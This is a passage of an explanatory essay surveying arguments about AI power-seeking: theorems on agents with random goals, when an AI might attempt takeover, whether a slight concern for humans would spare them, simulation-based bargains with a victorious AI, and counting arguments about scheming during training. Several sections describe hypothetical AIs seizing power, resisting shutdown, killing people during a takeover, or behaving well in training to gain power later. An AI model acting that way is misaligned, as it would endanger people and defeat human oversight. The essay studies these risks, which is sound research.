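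He first considers a single decision with no later choices. If there are two options, the AI is exactly as likely to prefer either one. If there are more, he proves that each of *n* options has at least a

1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

chance of being the AI's choice, provided that no two options could lead to exactly the same future. With three options, that is at least 25% each, so none can have more than a 50% chance.

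This isn't very comforting if one of the three options is to exterminate humanity, since that option also gets at least 25%. But the minimum shrinks quickly as the number of options grows, to about 0.1% with eleven options.

Gallow does find three ways in which random desires favour some choices over others.

The AI is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, and averages are rarely extreme. If an option could lead to any of four futures with equal probability, its value to an AI with random goals varies only half as much as the value of a certain future. The gamble is therefore less likely to be the AI's favourite or least favourite option. In one of Gallow's examples, the AI has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three options, and about 33% and 29% chances of choosing the other two.

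The AI is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. There are three possible futures, and it keeps its desires in two of them. If each future is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability that it keeps its desires is two in three.

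The AI is more likely to make choices that leave it more options later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day and ends when the AI takes one. If there are ten prizes, the first has only a 10% chance of being its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that the AI waits.

That is much better than even odds, but Gallow argues that wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting power or survival. He imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many possible plans begin with a round of roulette, and only one begins with the safe option. So an AI with random desires that picks a whole plan at the start will probably play roulette.

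He finds it similarly hard to say what these biases would mean for people. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to kill them would depend on how they responded, which could leave a lot to chance. Other agents also often force decisions on an AI, so it might face fewer choices without them.

Even if the biases did favour extermination, that wouldn't make it likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that we need to study which desires AI systems will actually have.

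### An objection to Gallow

When Gallow posted a draft online in 2023, one critic objected that none of his models included an action like those people worry about, such as acquiring resources or improving technology. Those actions are useful because of what they let the AI do afterwards. The critic thought Gallow's main result was wrong to compare one complete plan with another.

Suppose an AI can bring about any of 10 results with its present technology, or any of 90 others if it first improves that technology. Every plan is certain to work, and each of the 100 results is equally likely to be the AI's favourite. If you compare one plan from each group, the AI is equally likely to prefer either, as Gallow proved. But there is a 90% chance that its favourite result is one of the 90, in which case it begins by improving its technology.

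Gallow replied that two biases work against each other in cases like this. There are more plans that begin by gaining power, but those plans may leave more to chance, which counts against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the more complicated world the critic had described. In the small example nothing is left to chance, so only the first bias applies.

The example also assumes that the AI cares only about the result it gets. Gallow allows the AI to care about everything that happens along the way, including its own actions. An AI that loves calculating pi might not want to pause to repurpose humanity's atoms, even if doing so would let it calculate more digits later. If an AI valued every complete history separately, better technology would be useful only if it gave the AI more histories to choose from.

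Gallow's assumption that attitudes to different futures are unrelated looks like the weakest part of his model. Under it, learning that an AI loves a future with a million paperclips gives you no evidence about whether it would like one with a million and one. Few goals that anyone can describe are like that. If an AI values similar futures similarly, it can use extra resources to push the world further in a direction it likes. So the critic is probably right that resources would be useful to many more AIs than Gallow's results suggest. But this conclusion relies on an assumption about AIs' goals, so it is no longer a prediction made in complete ignorance of them.

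### Tarsney's four kinds of power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the thesis. He models agents that maximise expected utility and whose utility functions are drawn at random. He assumes very little about the draw, only that it is symmetric, doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance, and almost never produces an agent that values every outcome equally.

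Tarsney measures an agent's power by the probabilities it can bring about. An agent that can make rain certain, make sunshine certain, or give them any probabilities in between has more power than one that faces a 50% chance of each whatever it does. He proves results for four ways of making this comparison.

| What the more powerful position offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
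| Everything the weaker position offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it than the weaker one |
| Everything the weaker position offers, plus room to shift the odds further in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| The same as the first row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| The same as the second row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

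An example with two cafés shows what relabelling does. One serves tea or coffee, and the other serves only juice. The first café doesn't offer everything the second does, because it has no juice, but it would if juice were relabelled as tea. A customer with random tastes prefers the first café two times out of three.

Survival usually counts as power in the sense of the first row, because an agent that survives can still act, or it can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died. Money, energy and computing power come close to fitting the second row, since they help with almost anything an agent might attempt.

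Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. An ability is always worth having if an agent can get it without giving anything up, but the same is true of birthday candles, and nobody expects AIs to hoard those. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to gain more power in the sense of the second row, whatever its goals.

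His definitions are demanding, though. Nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities as it opens others, so one position will rarely offer everything that another does. Tarsney proves that no measure can avoid this problem by giving every position a score for power and letting us predict that a random agent would go for the higher score.

### Ten outcomes and two kinds of agent

Tarsney's proof compares two positions an agent could be in, and it is easiest to follow with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can *remove* an outcome of its choice, leaving each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. In the second, it can *boost* an outcome of its choice to a probability of 3/12, leaving each of the other nine at 1/12.

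An easily pleased agent values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the remaining one at 0. If it removes the bad outcome, it is certain to get a good one, so its expected utility is 1. If it boosts a good outcome instead, it still has a 1/12 chance of getting the bad one, so its expected utility is 11/12.

Suppose a hard-to-please agent faces ten equally likely outcomes and values one at 1 and the other nine at 0. If it removes a bad outcome, the probability of the good one rises from 0.1 to 1/9, or about 0.111. If it instead triples the weight of the good outcome, the probability rises to 3/12, or 0.25.

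| | Remove an outcome | Boost an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent | 1 | 0.917 |
| Hard-to-please agent | 0.111 | 0.25 |

So the easily pleased agent chooses to remove and the hard-to-please agent chooses to boost. Both kinds of agent are compatible with symmetry, because any of the ten outcomes could be the odd one out. (Neither quite meets Tarsney's other conditions, but random draws that do meet them can come as close as you like to producing only one kind.)

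A measure of power that scored "remove" higher would wrongly predict what a population of hard-to-please agents would choose, and one that scored "boost" higher would be wrong about easily pleased agents. A measure that scored the two equally would be wrong about both populations. To predict which position a random AI would choose, we would need to know something about its goals, such as how many outcomes would satisfy it.

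### Why near-absolute power is different

*Absolute power*, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes every possibility that any other position offers, so choosing it involves no trade-off. Both agents would value it at 1. The hard-to-please agent would value it four times as much as boosting an outcome. The easily pleased agent would gain nothing from it if that agent could already remove the bad outcome.

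No real AI could have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than to AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope to come close to it.

He leaves open how much risk an AI with random goals would take to get it. The ten outcomes can give a rough idea. Suppose each outcome has a 10% chance if the AI does nothing. If it tries to seize power, it gets its favourite outcome if it succeeds and its least favourite if it fails.

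The easily pleased agent expects 0.9 from doing nothing, so it tries only if its chance of success is above 90%. The hard-to-please agent expects 0.1, so it tries if its chance is above 10%. An agent whose values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 expects 0.5, so it tries if its chance is above 50%.

Without knowing which of these an AI resembles, we can't predict whether it would attempt a takeover with a 30% chance of success, but all three would try at 99%. A deal that gave the AI a better life without a takeover would raise the chance of success each would require. Even then, the more likely a takeover is to succeed, the less we need to know about the AI's goals to predict an attempt.

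### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three versions of the instrumental convergence thesis:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that success would mean the permanent and catastrophic disempowerment of humanity.

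The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on the claim that AIs are likely to try. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues don't establish this claim. Their clearest result concerns shutdown. An AI that aimed to disempower people would have reason to resist being switched off, but that doesn't show that AIs are likely to have that aim.

He also questions whether the danger they describe would be hard to remove. Suppose developers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI could never leave. In each state, it might count sheep in a slightly different way. The example with the two rooms had three places to stay apart from shutdown. If Dreamland contained 97 more, the same counting argument would make Dreamland the best choice for at least 97% of random rewards, if staying put were all that mattered.

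One could accept this result, but then developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or one could reply that a sensible AI would see that all these ways of counting sheep are much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with that reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

His deeper objection is that we can learn little about what an agent will do by reshuffling its values. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If the numbers were reshuffled at random, he would prefer one of the crimes three times out of four, the same share as in the shutdown example. But he isn't 75% likely to commit a crime, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous. His values have causes, such as how he grew up, and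 those causes make some reshufflings more likely than others.

This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. It would be much less reassuring if training were bad at instilling the values people want, because whatever shapes an AI's values might then favour harmful or arbitrary ones. Thorstad is optimistic largely because language models already show moral understanding, which is evidence about training rather than about random goals.

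Thorstad asks why an AI would want so much power. Tarsney's exception, in which an AI has near-absolute power within reach, comes closest to an answer, because nearly every goal benefits from absolute power. Thorstad says most people find world domination unappealing as well as unrealistic. The lack of appeal is hard to explain in Tarsney's model, since an agent with absolute power could use it to arrange a quiet life.

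But people may object to what they would have to do to get the power. If outcomes include the past as well as the result, someone who betrays everyone to become ruler can't have absolute power in Tarsney's sense, because they can no longer bring about an outcome in which the betrayal never happened. Tarsney accepts that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are described finely enough. So his exception applies well to an AI that cares only about the result, but much less well to one that objects to lying, stealing or killing to achieve it.

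Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an AI's goals, we should consider it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. The AI might then still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Thorstad would answer that we do know something, because people train AIs and try to make them dislike seeking power. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs' goals will be close to random, and he allows that they might predictably turn out benign.

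The last step, from power to catastrophe, is also incomplete. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. An AI and humanity would probably want different things, and people wouldn't defer, so an AI with near-absolute power would have to be able to overrule them. People would then be disempowered, but whether they survived would depend on what the AI wanted the power for, and a theorem that treats its goals as unknown can't determine that.

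## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

Suppose an AI has taken over and, among many other things, cares slightly about people staying alive. Christiano and Greenblatt think this would probably save most people, because sparing them would take only a tiny fraction of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably wouldn't. Much of their disagreement is about what caring slightly would mean.

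### A share or a price

A reader of the Redwood Research notes explained the problem using fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Even someone who likes some variety might be happy with their five favourite fruits and never buy apples if apples ranked tenth.

The reader then supposed that preserving Earth would make the AI lose one galaxy. That might be a billionth or less of everything the AI could reach, but a galaxy like ours has about 100 billion stars, and the AI could turn all of them into whatever it likes best.

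An AI with a *proportional concern* for people sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for them, however rich it gets. If that share is a billionth and roughly 20 billion galaxies are in reach, 20 galaxies go to people. Preserving Earth uses up only one, so the AI preserves it.

If the AI has an *absolute concern*, it puts a fixed value on people's survival and compares this with what else it could do with the same resources. Say it values humanity as much as a million stars' worth of paperclips. That sounds generous, but the galaxy is worth 100,000 times as much to it, so it lets people die. To save them, it would have to value humanity more than 100 billion stars, which is hardly a slight concern. (An AI that could never leave the solar system would have no galaxies to lose, so a much weaker absolute concern might be enough.)

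Two simple utility functions show where the difference comes from. Let W be the AI's total resources, x what it spends on its own projects and y what it spends on people. An AI with an absolute concern might have the utility

U = x + v

if people live and U = x if they don't. If sparing them uses up c, it does so only when v is greater than c. An AI with a proportional concern might instead have the utility

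U = (1 − s) ln x + s ln y

Its best choice is then y = sW, so it spends the share s on people whether W is one planet or the whole reachable universe. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of x is worth the same to the AI, so one more galaxy adds little value when it already has billions.

The reader thought Greenblatt was assuming diminishing returns of this sort without admitting it. Greenblatt denied this and said he used "slight concern" to mean enough concern for the AI to actually spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on people. He called what the reader had described a slight preference. He thinks people often have the stronger kind of concern. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, because they care about what they do to the people already alive as well as about how matter ends up arranged. He accepts that an AI that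 cared only about the final arrangement would have no reason to favour humans, who merely happened to be using the matter first.

This makes his estimate clearer but harder to defend. An AI could easily like people somewhat without its concern for them growing with its wealth, so the chance of a concern that grows must be lower. The reader thought fixed shares described humans fairly well but were a poor fit for AIs trained by trial and error. Another critic thought an advanced mind that ignored the size of the stakes in this way would be worse at many other tasks. Greenblatt replied that it is far from obvious that every advanced mind would value resources in proportion to their quantity. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has yet observed a mind making choices about resources on the scale of planets and galaxies.

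A slight concern for humans would be more likely to be enough if the AI were risk-averse in resources. If such an AI already has nearly everything that resources can give it, an extra galaxy adds almost nothing, and even a weak absolute concern for humans could outweigh that gain.

The reader also gave a reason not to rely on what an AI says it would do. An AI that chooses partly at random, favoring the options it likes more, might pick "preserve Earth" 1% of the time when that takes a single decision. If preserving Earth instead takes five separate decisions, and the AI has the same 1% chance of continuing at each one, the chance that it goes through with the plan is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. These numbers are illustrative, and an AI that stuck to its plans would be much more likely to preserve Earth. But a concern that appears in quick answers could disappear over a long project in this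 way.

Another commenter estimated how much computing could be done with the matter around a living person. The estimate assumes that an 80 kg person needs surroundings weighing 100 times as much as they do, and that an advanced computer can perform 10³⁵ operations per second for each kilogram. In one second of the person's life, that matter could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations, which would take all of today's computers around 3 billion years.

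Greenblatt asked whether humans who met aliens living happily on their own planet would turn them into computers. A commenter answered with aliens whose conventional morality tells them to build a paperclip-maximising AI and let it turn everyone into paperclips, including the children. Many humans would probably demand to intervene by force, however strongly the aliens objected. If so, human respect for weaker beings has limits. But they would be intervening to save children, which doesn't show that they would kill a harmless species for its matter.

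### Rival concerns

Even a proportional concern for humans might be too small if the AI has many other concerns. Raymond Arnold, who also commented on the notes, suggested that an AI might want to give similar small shares to so many things that the share for people would be smaller than what the AI lost by slowing down.

By the earlier estimate, the AI would lose one part in 60 billion of what it could reach if it delayed by a month. If it divided everything equally among its concerns, humanity's share would be enough to allow that delay as long as the AI had fewer than 60 billion concerns. With a trillion concerns, humanity's share would allow a delay of less than two days.

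Arnold also thought Greenblatt's side was too quick to conclude that an AI would probably spare people because doing so would take few resources. The small amount of resources shows how little concern would be needed, but not how likely an AI is to have a concern of the right form. He wouldn't put the chance that an AI spares people out of niceness above about 25%, and his own estimate was much lower.

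Someone else pointed out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as it cares about humans. It could move people into shelters for a while, but sheltering whole ecosystems would be much harder. An AI that also cared about other species might therefore have to give up much more to protect them. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about what humans want, though he acknowledged the point.

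### Something like humans

An AI might also satisfy its concern without keeping the people who exist now alive. One commenter compared this to a child who wants a pet but is satisfied with a plush toy. If an AI likes some of the things humans do, it might find an imitation that takes fewer resources just as good.

The AI might also keep Earth but improve it in ways that leave no room for us. An AI trained as a personal assistant might want a world with plenty of rewarding work for personal assistants. Another might want to make the planet beautiful, or full of law-abiding inhabitants. If weak motives can determine what happens to Earth, these could do so as easily as a wish to preserve humanity. Greenblatt replied that the AI could remake the planet and still keep people alive elsewhere with very few resources. That is true, but the AI would have to want those particular people to live.

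Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that giving an AI a few human-like values differs from giving it all human values at a low weight. They add that its preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or anaesthetise animals that insect larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to alter them first.

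They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They give examples of how it might interpret this:

- It grants any wish, and humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for that.
- It keeps people apart so they can't hurt one another, and all but the most careful ruin their lives or minds with foolish wishes.
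- It satisfies people's spite and desire for revenge as readily as their love.
- It holds everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.
- It digitises everyone's brain and leaves them alone in a simulated world, where the first people to master the system become dictators until the stars die.

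Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and don't expect any particular one. Most would be horrifying, but only the first clearly ends in extinction, though the nematodes might also leave little room for people. So the list gives strong reason to doubt that survivors would have a good future, but much weaker reason to doubt that anyone would survive. The argument about editing bears more on survival, because an AI could change people so much that nobody would recognise them as the same people.

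### Aliens who would pay

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if someone else rewarded it for doing so. When Arnold asked Greenblatt how much of his optimism about a slight motive came from such rewards, Greenblatt guessed 60%, with the other 40% from the AI's own concern.

The simplest possibility is that the AI one day meets aliens who care about humans, but probably not for a long time. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the nearest aliens who are spreading through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, because any closer ones would already have taken Earth. At that distance, they and the AI would take about 50 million years to meet, even if both expanded at nearly the speed of light.

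The AI wouldn't have to keep anyone alive for all that time. It could scan people's brains, store the scans and offer them to any aliens who wanted them. Arnold thinks this would usually be the better business decision, because when the AI has to choose, it doesn't yet know which aliens exist or what they will pay for. Some might want people living freely around their own star, but others might prefer an untouched copy from the 21st century, or want humans only for a zoo. Stored minds would suit nearly all of them, and competition would push up the price. The AI would lose only buyers who insisted that the original people had lived on without interruption.

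Greenblatt replied that scanning everyone would also take time, because the AI would have to reach people before its industry killed them. That delay might be about as long as the delay from sheltering them, so keeping their bodies alive would slow the AI only slightly more. He also said he would find it surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered as bad as death. Arnold thought such advanced aliens might treat our wishes more like we treat the wishes of trees than those of dogs.

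Whether stored people have survived is partly a matter of definition. Greenblatt counts people as dead if their scans are never run, but he expects the AI to run the scans if it has any motive to, because doing so would use so little energy. Another commenter thought many people, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on, would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens to keep in a zoo. If the aliens mostly want scans, their payments make it more likely that something of humanity survives, but do much less for people who want to go on living on Earth.

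### A test the AI cannot recognise

Matolcsi's own proposal is a form of acausal trade, in which agents who can't meet or communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Here the partners are an AI that has defeated the humans in its world and humans in another world who kept control of their AI. Rolf Nelson suggested a similar idea on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it briefly under the name "anthropic capture".

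The successful humans use a small part of their resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the humans test whether it prevents the creation of other dangerous AIs, leaves people alone, and alters itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, while an AI that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

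An AI that has just won in the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these tests. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible and puts the chance of a test at t. Sparing people gains it ten planets in a test and loses it one planet, Earth, in reality. So it should spare them if

10t > 1 − t

which means that t must be above 1/11, or about 9%.

Earth is only part of what the AI would lose, since sparing people would also slow its expansion. Matolcsi thinks a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, even if expanding aliens were taking space in the meantime. The successful humans would have to offer enough to make up for that. If they are successful in a share h of all worlds and pay a share f of their resources in each, the trade is worthwhile for a risk-neutral AI when

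h × f > (1 − h) × (1 / 100 million)

| Share of worlds where humans keep control | Share of resources they would have to pay there |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 hundred-millionth |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 millionth |
| 1 in a million | About 1% |
| 1 in a billion | Ten times everything they have |

So the trade could work even if human success is quite rare, but not if it is extraordinarily rare. Whether it works also depends on the AI's goals. Matolcsi expects an even better bargain with an AI that mainly wants to survive. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an AI aligned with humans, give it a 50% chance of survival if it merely left people alone, and at most 25% if it harmed them needlessly. But some AIs might want things that no decent person would provide, and the trade would then fail unless the two sides found an acceptable substitute.

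### Soares's replies

Soares had already argued that a good understanding of decision theory wouldn't lead an AI to share the universe with us. In his view, humans can't persuade it to give up half the universe by promising to give back less than half. Nor can they threaten to make simulated copies of it suffer, since a sensible agent ignores threats so that nobody has a reason to make them. Matolcsi agrees with both points, but he asks for one planet rather than half the universe, and he offers a reward larger than what the AI gives up.

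Soares's main objection to this version is that successful worlds may be rare. He and Matolcsi mostly discuss this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split history into branches that all exist. Someone who puts humanity's chances at 20% needn't believe that it succeeds in 20% of branches. You might think there is a 10% chance that the billionth digit of pi is a 7, but whatever the digit is, it is the same in every branch. Likewise, if alignment is too hard for a civilisation like ours, it may be too hard in almost every branch.

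Suppose that success required 75 coin flips to all land the right way. Humans would then succeed in one branch out of 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². Only about 10²¹ stars are within reach, so even if the survivors traded away all of them, they could offer less than one star for each branch that failed.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought this was far too pessimistic. Small chance events affect who falls ill, which children are born and therefore who works on AI safety. If a single researcher's career makes even a tiny difference to the outcome, the odds can't be as bad as one in 2⁷⁵. Soares clarified that he meant the figure as the point at which survivors couldn't afford a star, and that he was thinking of people who already see an AI's factories coming towards them. He thought 75 chance events would very likely be enough if history could split 50 years earlier. But the odds could be far better than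 one in 2⁷⁵ and still be too low, since the table shows that even one success in a billion would be too few to pay for a year's delay.

Survivors whose history split from ours recently would have the most reason to care about us, but there might be very few of them. There would be more survivors whose history split from ours earlier, but they would feel less attached to us and have many more doomed civilisations to rescue. Other species might also help, through a kind of insurance pool in which those that succeed rescue those that fail. Soares expected that successful members would have to contribute a lot, because members would tend to fail for the same reasons.

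After Matolcsi proposed a bet and they tried to agree on its terms, he gave up one of his objections, that survivors couldn't tell which failed civilisations had really existed and would waste most of their money on imaginary ones. He accepted that survivors could wait until a real alien species in their own territory was about to launch a misaligned AI, and make the offer to that AI. Other AIs couldn't tell whether they were in the same position, so they would have a reason to behave well.

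But Soares argued that the benefactors then don't need a simulation. They could show themselves, buy the defeated species from the AI for one star and give that species a second star. He thinks the proposal amounts to the AI selling us to aliens, and that our future would probably be strange rather than pleasant, because few of the many bidders would be our friends. He conceded that the share of buyers who would be honouring a bargain rather than following a whim is not vanishingly small. This concession partly supports Matolcsi, but it doesn't resolve Arnold's worry about the other bidders.

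### Would anyone keep the bargain?

The successful humans would be paying for something they no longer needed. Matolcsi wants people to commit now, because he suspects he will feel less strongly about it after surviving for a million years. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that anyone could make such a commitment binding. A child might vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore it. Matolcsi answered that the adult probably would honour a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of their money on them. Another commenter noted that the AI wouldn't know whether humans would pay either, and that even a 50% chance of payment could be worth taking. The humans would then have to offer about twice as much.

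A victorious AI could also run simulations in which young AIs do well by ignoring humans. If AIs win in nearly every world, they could easily create more simulations than the humans do. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations. Many people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while a paperclip maximiser wouldn't give up more than Earth was worth to it in paperclips. This is a good answer if the young AI compares total rewards, but it is less convincing if the AI simply counts simulations and goes along with the majority.

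An AI might also ignore the simulation argument entirely. Matolcsi admits that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never give up a planet because of an argument about simulators they had never seen, and an AI could be like them.

Even an AI that accepted the argument might kill many people while taking over. Matolcsi proposes reducing its reward in proportion to the number of people it kills, but losing a few planets would matter little to it compared with a better chance of gaining the universe. He expects such an AI to leave Papua New Guinea alone, but thinks it might well use nuclear weapons on the United States if that brought it closer to victory. He agrees with Christiano that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but rejects the claim that AI has a more than 80% chance of killing literally everyone.

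## Which goals training is likely to produce

Whether an AI would care even slightly about people depends on where its goals come from. Training makes some goals far more likely than others, whereas the theorems about random utility functions assume an even spread. People disagree about which goals training makes more likely.

### The counting argument

MIRI makes a simple *counting argument*. It argues that most possible goals leave no room for people, so the AI will probably be hostile or indifferent unless there is a good reason to expect training to produce one of the few friendly goals.

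Carlsmith gave a more careful version of this argument in a report on *scheming*, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well, such as wanting to do the task properly. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now is the best way to pursue it. Many more goals are therefore compatible with being a high-scoring schemer than a high-scoring honest AI. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

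Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. They take an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. The training data put no limits on the answers to the other problems, and each answer could be any of 19,999 sums. The number of rules that fit the training data perfectly is therefore

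19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

Almost none of these rules would get even half of the remaining problems right. But networks trained this way do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

Networks that fit the training data but fail on new examples are easy to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained some classifiers to get the training examples right and everything else wrong. The settings of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. The ordinary network classified 98.5% of new examples correctly, while the bad networks near it classified less than 53% correctly. Guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training clearly doesn't select at random among the networks that fit the data.

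Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice only because people make dice so that each side is equally likely to come up. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

The 0.1% figure needs more support than the failure of the counting argument, since refuting one argument for expecting scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope do give some positive reasons. For example, networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. But they only sketch these reasons, which is weak support for such a confident estimate.

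### Counting networks instead of goals

Several people replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted combinations of a network's numerical settings, not the rules they produce. Training adjusts these settings, and many combinations can produce the same rule. A simple rule leaves most of the settings free to vary, so more combinations produce it than produce a complex rule.

An example with made-up proportions shows how much this matters. Suppose that one in a billion possible settings makes a network add correctly, and that nearly all the others make it give arbitrary answers. The chance that a network with arbitrary answers gets all 992 training problems right is

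(1 / 19,999)^992 ≈ 10^−4,267

which is vastly smaller than one in a billion. So nearly all the settings that fit the training data are ones that add correctly. Counting settings therefore predicts that the network will learn to add, as it does.

One of the commenters then argued that goals are different. Training problems eliminate networks with arbitrary answers because those networks get the problems wrong. But an AI that can plan ahead and knows it is in training will give the right answers whatever its goal is, so more training problems would not eliminate bad goals. The commenter accepted that counting is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think the AI can't or won't scheme.

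So the order in which an AI learns things matters a great deal. No network can deceive anyone at the start of training. If it acquires decent goals before it can hide bad ones, it may have no reason to scheme once it is able to. If it becomes a capable planner first, a good training score is much weaker evidence of good goals, because the AI could be behaving well to hide bad ones.

A small experiment with a video game supports the more hopeful view, at least for simple systems. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this. An astronomical number of strange goals would have fitted those games too, but the agent learned to go for the coin. (It also had no idea that it was in training, so it couldn't have schemed.)

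*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a blog post from May 2026, uses a puzzle about circles to question whether "a random goal" means anything. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. There is no right answer until someone says how to choose the line. The chance is one in three if you choose the line's two endpoints at random, one in two if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one in four if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

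A critic replied that friendly goals are very unlikely to be chosen under almost any method, unless somebody builds friendliness into the method. The blogger answered that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. Nobody knows whether an ordinary selection process could favour sparing people as easily.

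The two views were closer than they sound. The critic guessed offhand that a random superintelligent network would have practically no chance of being friendly, but that starting from a model trained on human text might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training might raise it to about 50%. On those numbers, the chance of a friendly AI depends almost entirely on training and very little on how many goals are possible.

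### What an AI might get from human text

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing (*pre-training*), then use feedback and further tasks to shape how it behaves (*post-training*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that this training gives AI a very different starting point from the one pessimists imagine.

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei writes that pessimists tend to assume an AI has a single narrow goal and works out everything else from it. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models take on a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pre-training. Post-training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than create a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do its work, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods, such as seeking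 power, from its goal alone.

If this is right, an AI's goals are more likely to resemble those of characters in human writing than to be drawn at random from all the goals a mind could have. Most of those characters would not kill everyone to make slightly more paperclips, but some would do it for other reasons. Amodei suggests that an AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players. It might also have the equivalent of a psychotic personality, or enjoy being an evil mastermind. He rejects the idea that misalignment is probable "from first principles" but still considers it a real danger.

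*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay written for a contest on AI risk, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, much as a brilliant and well-read person could care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no drives of their own. Living things die unless they maintain themselves, so natural selection gave them an urge to survive and compete for resources. On Heylighen's account, a language model instead gets its goals from its user and absorbs human values along with human knowledge.

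The people who wrote the text used to train AI want to survive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI could copy ordinary human self-preservation and moral failings, which would be much more dangerous in something with superhuman abilities. A copied wish to survive might be weaker than an evolved one, but an AI that acted on it would still resist being switched off.

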